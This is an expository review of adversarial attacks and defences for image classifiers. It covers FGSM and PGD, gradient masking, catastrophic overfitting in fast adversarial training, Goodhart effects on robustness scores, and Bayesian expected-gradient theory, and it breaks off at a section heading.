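# Expected-gradient and variational defences for image classifiers, and whether robustness to known attacks carries over to new ones

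## Background: adversarial examples, threat models and generative classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts using labelled pictures. A network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The most widely used defence trains the network on the attacks its designers know. Two other families of defence are meant to protect the classifier without training it on particular attacks. One averages over many networks so that the signal an attacker would follow cancels out. The other builds a statistical model of what pictures of each class look like and picks the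 class under which the input is most probable.

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reproduce the example.

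### The attacker's problem

Training reduces a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when a network with weights θ gives the picture x its correct label y, and large when it does not. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to push the loss up. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's problem is

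max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where δ is the change to the picture and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. An attack is a procedure that searches S for a change that works.

The set S is part of a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one chosen beforehand (a targeted attack). They regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

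Real attackers may have far more freedom than S usually allows. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as an ordinary picture. In one of its examples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the video to evade a copyright filter. The viewers do not mind the cropping, so the change need not be small. Most experiments still use the narrower definition because they can test a defence precisely when S is well defined.

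### Limits on the change

Most threat models use a norm to limit the size of the perturbation δ, and attacks within such a limit are called norm-bounded. A simple example is a three-by-three-pixel image of a white vertical stroke in the middle column, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change to the picture | l-infinity: largest change to any pixel | l2: overall Euclidean size | l0: number of pixels changed |
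|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |
| One pixel of the stroke darkens by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The whole stroke moves one column to the right | 1 | 2.45 | 6 |

An l-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the faint change to every pixel, while an l0 limit of one pixel, a type of constraint that *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) studies, allows only the single dark spot. Moving the stroke is the largest change by the first two measures, although a person would still see the same stroke. Spatial attacks exploit this mismatch. The method in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) moves pixels along a smooth flow field instead of changing their colours, and replaces the norm limit with a penalty on local distortion.

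According to *σ-zero* (2024), the three most popular collections of test pictures are MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The usual l-infinity limit on MNIST is 0.3, which is fairly modest because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. The limit cannot go much higher because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses an l-infinity limit of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit file) or an l2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an l-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet.

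These limits allow quite different sets of changes. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Changing all of them by 8/255, the usual l-infinity limit, gives an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5. But the l2 limit allows a single number to change by 0.5, which is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit. Robustness to one set of changes therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other.

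### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a list of numbers that records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The attacker then keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

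x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Tiny changes do so much damage because their effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, an FGSM step of size ε shifts the output by ε · m · n. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the output shifts by about 7.8, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

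Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for the curvature that FGSM ignores. It starts from a random point inside the allowed set, computes the gradient there and moves each value a small distance in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then projects any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel began at 0.5 and the limit is 0.3, a step that takes it to 0.805 ends at 0.8. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and with 7 steps of 2/255 inside the limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For a handful of test pictures, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers only attacks that search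 the same set S.

Both attacks need the network's weights. A white-box attacker has these weights and full knowledge of the defence. A black-box attacker can only send images to the classifier and observe its answers, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, on the old security principle that a defence should still work when its design is public. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction may stay secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

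### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Ideally, an image would count only if the classifier is right for every δ in S, but computing this is intractable in general. Experimenters instead run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. For example, a single MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts.

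The gap can be very large when a defence causes gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identify three causes: operations without a usable derivative, which give missing or wrong gradients; randomness, which changes the gradient on every run; and very long chains of computation, which make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on these effects. Their new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. They attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step.

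Masking can also arise from the scale of a network's output scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that the computer rounded nearly every entry of the gradient to zero, which made PGD fail. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions.

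Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without them "of very limited utility". There are warning signs of gradient masking, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a network with injected noise can show none of the usual signs and still owe its score to masking.

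AutoAttack, the standard battery that Croce and Hein built, removes some of the guesswork. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the ordinary loss;
2. the same procedure with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot flatten;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients.

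AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test. It is least dependable on some of the defences most relevant to this report. When setting up *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack was reliable on them. Many defences that average over networks, and some generative classifiers, belong to one of these groups and need attacks designed specifically for them.

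### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of pictures, keeps the correct labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and starts again with the next batch.

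Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training, with FGSM, to cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained on unaltered images. In principle, a small loss for every δ in S guarantees that no permitted attack can succeed. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the designer has to fix S in advance.

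### Generative classifiers and the variational bound

The networks so far are discriminative classifiers. They learn p(y|x), the probability of each label given the picture, directly. A generative classifier learns how pictures of each class are distributed, p(x|y), and combines this with the prior p(y), the frequency of the class. Bayes' rule then gives the label:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

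with the sum running over all classes y′. Suppose a model assigns a picture the value 0.006 under "cat" and 0.002 under "dog". If the two classes are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.001), or 75%. If dogs are four times as common as cats, it drops to 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0016), about 43%, and the answer changes to "dog". Most work on images assumes equal priors, so that the class with the highest p(x|y) wins. The method needs that value for every class, and as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes, the cost grows in proportion to the number of classes.

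The difficulty lies in computing p(x|y) at all. Many generative models first draw hidden variables z (for a digit, one might imagine slant and stroke width) and then draw a picture given z. The probability of a picture is a sum over every z that could have produced it, and for a neural network nobody can evaluate that sum exactly. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replace it with a variational bound, also known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO. They introduce q(z|x), a computable guess at which hidden variables lie behind the picture, and use the inequality

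log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) ]

where E_q is the average over z drawn from q. The right-hand side is computable. It falls short of the true value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guess q and the true distribution of z given x, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. A classifier conditions every term on the class and computes one bound per class.

Classification depends on the differences between the classes' log-likelihoods, so unequal shortfalls in the bound can reverse a decision. In the cat-and-dog example with equal priors, "cat" leads by log 3, about 1.1. If the bound falls short by 2.0 for "cat" and by 0.5 for "dog", "dog" gets a probability of 60%, although "cat" is more probable under the underlying model. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) notes more generally that replacing the likelihood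 with a lower bound does not guarantee good performance.

The word "variational" covers three things in this literature:

- **Likelihoods from variational autoencoders.** These are models of the hidden-variable kind just described, which Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, turn into classifiers.
- **Likelihoods from diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to a picture. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, compute the bound from its prediction error, so that the class under which the model predicts the noise best wins.
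- **Approximate distributions over network weights.** In a Bayesian neural network the weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, fit an approximation to that distribution by optimising a variational bound, and average predictions over networks sampled from it.

A Bayesian network whose weights are fitted with a variational bound is still discriminative, because the bound isn't used to score images. The argument that such a network is robust relies on the expected gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over the sampled networks. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this average is zero under idealised conditions.

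### From known attacks to unseen ones

Mądry and colleagues found that, with large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness against PGD, even though both attacks obeyed the same l-infinity limit. Spatial and l0 attacks differ from FGSM even more than PGD does. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial robustness to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once it is used as a target, and robust accuracy against a familiar attack is an obvious candidate for such a target. The important test is therefore an unseen attack, one of a type that played no part in designing, training or tuning the defence. Does a defence shaped by known attacks work against others, and do averaged networks and generative classifiers, which need no attack to train on, work any better?

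## Goodhart's law and the ways a robustness score can mislead

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to steer the economy. The modern wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of this law. They stress that the problem is not limited to machine learning, since camouflage and disguises also fool people.

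Goodhart's law applies to image classifiers in two ways. A classifier's score for "cat" measures whether a picture shows a cat, and it works well on pictures nobody has tampered with. An attacker makes the score a target and finds pictures for which it is wrong. Researchers can also make robust accuracy a target. If they adjust a defence to raise that figure, it may rise without the defence becoming harder to fool.

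### When optimising a proxy does harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

For a defence, G would be its true robust accuracy, M the reported figure and ξ the difference between them. To represent optimisation, they consider only cases in which M exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold on M rises |
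|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected value of G stays below its maximum |
| Strong | G falls to its minimum |

The outcome depends on how often extreme values occur. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is then roughly

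E[G | M > m] ≈ m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

In this benign case, harder selection still improves the goal G, but by less than it raises the measure. If G and ξ are correlated, the goal still rises as long as G varies more than ξ.

The result is worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are fairly common, and the goal does not, because an extremely high M then nearly always comes from a large error. Earlier work that assumed the goal and error are independent found a weak Goodhart effect in this case. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the expected goal falls to its minimum.

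These limits do not carry over literally because robust accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the analysis leaves out malicious players. But it suggests checking whether the error in a robustness score can be very large and whether it is largest for the worst defences. Both can be true under gradient masking. In the single-step experiments described below, networks with no robustness at all score above 80% under a weak attack.

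### Three gaps between the score and real protection

A robustness score can overstate a defence's protection for three reasons. The attack used in the test may be weaker than the best allowed attack (an attack gap). The set of allowed attacks may be narrower than what a real attacker can do (a threat-model gap). Or researchers may have tried many defences and reported the one with the highest score (a selection gap).

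Two inequalities describe the attack gap and the threat-model gap. Let A be an attack that searches the allowed set S, and let T be a set of further changes, such as rotations, that a real attacker could also make. For a fixed classifier and a fixed set of test pictures,

accuracy under A ≥ accuracy over all of S ≥ accuracy over S ∪ T

If A finds a harmful change for 50 of 100 test pictures, accuracy under A is 50%. A perfect search of S might find one for 60, making accuracy over S 40%. If rotations then fool the classifier on 15 of the remaining 40, accuracy over S ∪ T is 25%. A better search or more freedom for the attacker can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. However, the inequalities do not limit the size of the drop, and they do not preserve the order of two defences, so the defence with higher accuracy under A may have lower accuracy over S.

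The attack gap exists because checking every change in S is usually impossible. A random sample gives a good estimate of average accuracy, but not of the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. They describe robustness as a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works.

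Robust accuracy can sometimes be calculated exactly for small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) did this in *Fast is better than free* for MNIST with an l-infinity limit of 0.1. One network scored 97.53% under PGD, and its exact robust accuracy was 96.8%, so the PGD score was only 0.7 points too high. The calculation was already too large at the usual limit of 0.3, and also for networks trained on larger images.

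The threat-model gap depends on who is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues describe several kinds of freedom, which run roughly from narrow to wide:

- changes that a person cannot detect;
- any change that preserves the content of a given picture;
- any input that looks genuine;
- any input that contains the required content;
- any input at all.

Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass its subject only needs to get it past an automated filter while keeping that person recognisable. Someone who wears a realistic mask needs to look like a real person, and there may be no original picture from which to measure a distance. A limit of 8/255 per pixel covers very little of what either of them could do. Using a stronger attack within S does not narrow this threat-model gap, and widening S does not improve the attack's search.

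### Picking the best of fifty defences

Suppose researchers test 50 defences, each with a true robust accuracy of 40%. Their test has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring defence will therefore score about 62% on average, even though its true accuracy is the same as that of the others.

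If the defences differ in true robust accuracy, part of the winner's excess over the mean is real, and the ratio of variances above gives that share. If true robust accuracy has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test error still has a standard deviation of 10 points, the share is 25 / (25 + 100), or 20%. The winner then scores about 65% on average, but its true robust accuracy is about 45%. If the standard deviations are swapped, the winner still scores about 65%, but its true robust accuracy is about 60%.

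An error of 10 points is much larger than the choice of test pictures would cause. With 1,000 pictures, that choice alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the best of the 50 would score between 43% and 44%. Differences between training runs can be far larger. Wong and colleagues repeated an earlier version of FGSM training on MNIST with ten random seeds (starting values for the random numbers used in training). Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares fast training methods on CIFAR-10 whose standard deviations range from under 0.1 to over 25 points, and suggests that luck contributes as much as design to the strongest published methods' results. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) removes some other sources of spurious gains by comparing more than twenty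 methods with the same network architecture, training settings and data.

A retest with fresh pictures and seeds would bring the winner in the first example back to about 40%. But a retest does not help if the attack fails in the same way every time. Choosing the highest score then favours whichever defence masks its gradients best, which widens the attack gap.

### Label leaking

Training on FGSM shows the attack gap most clearly, because experimenters can test the same network with FGSM and PGD under the same l-infinity limit. Researchers train on FGSM because it is faster than training on PGD. Wong and colleagues estimate that training with N-step PGD typically takes N times as long as ordinary training, and FGSM needs only one step.

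Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM pictures. It correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered pictures and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM pictures, depending on the size of the change. True robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures, because S includes the option of leaving the picture unchanged. The scores alone therefore show that FGSM was no longer finding the worst case.

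Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and recover the label. The effect disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and so does not use the true label.

Avoiding label leaking did not make the networks robust, however. After training on the least-likely-class attack, accuracy at a limit of 16/255 was 73.9% against a one-step attack but 1.5% against a many-step attack, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network against the many-step attack. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports leaking when the attack has no access to true labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. *Ensemble Adversarial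 Training* (2017) reports that changes crafted on an undefended network often fool a network trained on one-step attacks, which points to gradient masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues identified a more sudden failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes over the training pictures, a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD while it continues to resist FGSM. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

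| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

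In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked accuracy under both PGD and FGSM attacks during training. Around the 23rd pass over the data, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the FGSM score alone would have made the defence seem twice as good.

The failure comes from the way FGSM extrapolates from a single gradient. It finds the worst change in S only if the loss is close to linear there, so that the gradient at the picture also describes the loss nearby. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point in the allowed set:

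E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is random noise within the limit. A loss that is linear within S has an alignment of 1, and an alignment near 0 means that the gradients are almost unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Training against FGSM can reduce the loss at the one point FGSM tests in two ways. The network can become accurate throughout S, or its loss can curve near the image so that the gradient leads to a point the network classifies correctly. In the second case, errors remain elsewhere in S, and PGD still finds them because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

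### What triggers the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM started from the original picture moves every pixel value by the full allowance, so the network trains only on corners of the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with 10-step PGD and moving each perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, which rules out the corners as the cause.

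They argued that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. FGSM without any randomness, but with a smaller step of 7/255, reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A random start also only delayed the problem. It raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. However, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, point to a later method that avoids the collapse with larger changes, which is difficult to reconcile with this explanation.

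Label leaking is closely related. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) examined a collapsed network that scored 75.9% on unaltered pictures, 99.3% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. In a separate test, they gave each picture a random label, computed the FGSM step from that label and checked how often the network predicted it. Guessing would match the label 10% of the time, and a working attack would lower that rate. Collapsed networks trained with a limit of 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time; at 8/255, the rate peaked at about 40%. The networks were basing much of their prediction on the perturbation instead of the picture. A single channel in the first layer was largely responsible for the 99.3% score. Removing it cut FGSM accuracy to 13.0% and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures.

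Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused the collapse deliberately by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture, different for each class. At perturbation limits of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original pictures is stable. With a pattern about as strong as the limit, robust accuracy dropped to zero. A much weaker pattern had no effect, and a much stronger one was itself a robust cue. They conclude that the collapse is a shortcut, in which the network relies on easy features that an attacker can change and doesn't learn harder, robust ones.

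Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the perturbations of a collapsed network to backdoor triggers, which are patterns planted in training data to control a network's answers. At the end of training, one of their networks had 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. When they added a loss term that stops the perturbations for each class from becoming alike, accuracy fell to 44.15% under FGSM but rose to 33.99% under PGD, so the better defence had the lower FGSM score.

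The training loss barely shows when a network loses its robustness. Pan compared a collapsed network's weights with their running average over training, which had stayed robust. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness to 10-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%, so ordinary training does almost nothing to move the weights back. A weak multi-step test is also misleading, because accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness to 10-step PGD.

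Researchers have proposed many remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by strategy, including random noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under 10-step PGD drops by more than 8 points on held-out pictures. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. But Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run of the underlying method, the 10-step score stayed high on the held-out pictures while robustness on the test pictures disappeared. The same score also determines which version of the network to keep.

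The collapse can also occur in multi-step training. He et al. produced it in PGD training with few steps or large steps. But it does not always occur, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255.

### Norm-bounded tests as a necessary condition

Supporters of norm-bounded tests answer the complaint that real attackers have more freedom by saying that passing such a test is necessary for security but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and accept that robustness within it does not imply robustness in realistic settings. But they consider it "almost certainly the case" that a classifier which fails against norm-bounded changes will fail against more realistic attackers.

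The inequalities support this reply. If a real attacker can make every change in S and others besides, accuracy against that attacker can be no higher than accuracy over S. A classifier that scores 5% over S will score at most 5% against the attacker, so a low score is informative even though S is unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues take the same view of threat models, and argue that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be useful research but does not count as breaking the defence.

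The argument holds only if the real attacker can carry out every attack in S. Most experiments assume that the attacker can edit pixels directly, but someone wearing a mask in front of a camera cannot adjust each pixel by 8/255. A low score over S may therefore understate the classifier's robustness to that attacker.

High scores are a bigger problem, because accuracy over S can rise while accuracy over S ∪ T falls. If a new version of a defence raises accuracy over S from 40% to 50%, and accuracy over S ∪ T was 25% before, the inequalities allow the second figure to rise to 35% or fall to 15%. Researchers could therefore raise norm-bounded scores for years without any gain against rotations. A high reported score may not even show that a defence meets the necessary condition, because experimenters observe accuracy under A, not over S. For example, the network that reached 86.7% under FGSM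 had no measurable robustness to other changes within the same limit.

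## Averaged gradients: a proof of protection and its limits

A network that has collapsed under FGSM training still has a gradient, but following it leads the attacker to a harmless point. The hope with a Bayesian neural network is that the gradients of many sampled networks cancel, leaving the attacker no direction to follow. Carbone and colleagues argue that the cancellation is complete under ideal conditions. But their result concerns the gradient at ordinary pictures, and an attacker only needs one misclassified picture somewhere in the allowed set S.

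Bayesian training starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The training data D turn it into a posterior:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

Weights that explain the training labels well gain probability, and the others lose it. To classify a picture, the program draws n sets of weights from the posterior and averages the networks' predicted probabilities. The corresponding version of FGSM averages the gradients:

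x′ = x + ε · sign( (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(θᵢ, x, y) )

If the average is exactly zero, so is its sign, and the attack leaves the picture unchanged.

### The theorem

The result depends on the shape of the data. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, but real digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent numbers could. They therefore occupy a thin surface inside the space of all possible pictures, which mathematicians call the data manifold, M. The theorem states that

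E[ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) ] = 0 for almost every x on M

where E is the average over the posterior, and "almost every" allows exceptions that together have zero probability. It assumes that:

- the network is wide enough to represent any function the argument needs;
- the training data are unlimited, and training has run until the loss is zero on all of M;
- M is smooth almost everywhere;
- the prior does not favour some of the weights that fit the data over others;
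- the average runs over the true posterior, not an approximation to it.

### How the proof works

Earlier research had shown that, with unlimited data, training a sufficiently wide network drives the loss to zero everywhere on M. All networks in the posterior therefore make the same predictions on real images, although their predictions can differ on any other input.

If the loss is zero everywhere on M, it does not change as a picture moves along M, so any gradient is perpendicular to M. If M filled all the space around a picture, there would be no perpendicular directions. The loss would then be flat in a ball around the picture, and a gradient attack inside that ball would have no gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks can succeed only where the data have fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Having fewer dimensions does not guarantee that an attack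 will succeed, since a network can still be safe at many points of M.

The next step pairs each network f with one whose perpendicular gradient at a picture x is the opposite. Carbone and colleagues add to f a smooth function g that is zero on M and outside a small ball around x, and choose its slope at x so that the perpendicular gradient of the loss changes sign. Because the network is so wide, some set of weights reproduces f + g. On every real picture, f + g gives the same answers as f, so it has the same likelihood. With a neutral prior it also has the same posterior probability, so the two perpendicular gradients cancel in the average.

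For example, suppose each picture has only two pixel values, a and b, and b is zero in every real picture. If one network's score for the true class is 4 + 3b near a certain picture, another network with the score 4 − 3b fits the data equally well, because the two scores are equal when b is zero. To reduce the score, an attacker using the first network's gradient lowers b, while one using the second's raises it.

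However, the average gradient can be nonzero even if every network has an opposite. Suppose that eleven equally probable networks fit the data, ten with a perpendicular gradient of +1 and one with −1. Each has an opposite in the group, but the average is 9/11, or about 0.82. For opposite gradients to cancel, the weights that produce each must have the same total probability. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues state this requirement explicitly in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it under narrower assumptions.

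### The infinite-width version

The later proof uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the outputs for any finite set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. A covariance function K(x, x′) determines how closely the outputs for two inputs vary together. If the weights have independent bell-curve priors, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. After training on pictures x₁, …, x_N, its average output is

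m(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the coefficients aᵢ depend on the training data but not on x.

Bortolussi and colleagues assume that M is a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin. Let v be a direction perpendicular to it. In the simplest case K is a function g of the dot product x · x′, and the slope of the average output in the direction v is

Σ aᵢ g′(x · xᵢ) (v · xᵢ)

Every training picture lies in the subspace, so each v · xᵢ is zero, and so is the sum. The covariance function of a fully connected network also depends on x · x, but the slope of that term along v is 2(v · x), which is zero when x is in the subspace. The same argument applies to classification.

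The balance is exact here because of symmetry. Reflecting an input across the subspace changes neither its length nor its dot product with any training picture. Each function is therefore exactly as probable as its mirror image, which has the opposite perpendicular slope.

The same symmetry shows that a zero slope guarantees little. Moving x a distance t away from the subspace leaves every x · xᵢ unchanged and adds t² to x · x. The average output can depend on t only through t², so its slope is zero at t = 0, but the output may change a great deal at larger distances.

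This version of the theorem holds for any amount of training data. With limited data, some gradient can remain along M, pointing towards real pictures that the network handles less well. This version also concerns the network's output instead of its loss, which avoids a difficulty in the original. A smooth loss that is never negative is at a minimum wherever it is zero, so each network's loss gradient is already zero there and averaging has nothing to cancel. Averaging matters when the loss is small but positive, as it is for any real classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

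The proof assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace. If digits formed one, the pixel-by-pixel average of a 3 and a 7 would have to be another plausible digit. Bortolussi and colleagues do not prove that the result extends to curved surfaces, but they expect it to hold approximately there, because for many covariance functions only nearby training points affect the output, and a small piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat.

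### From the ideal case to real networks

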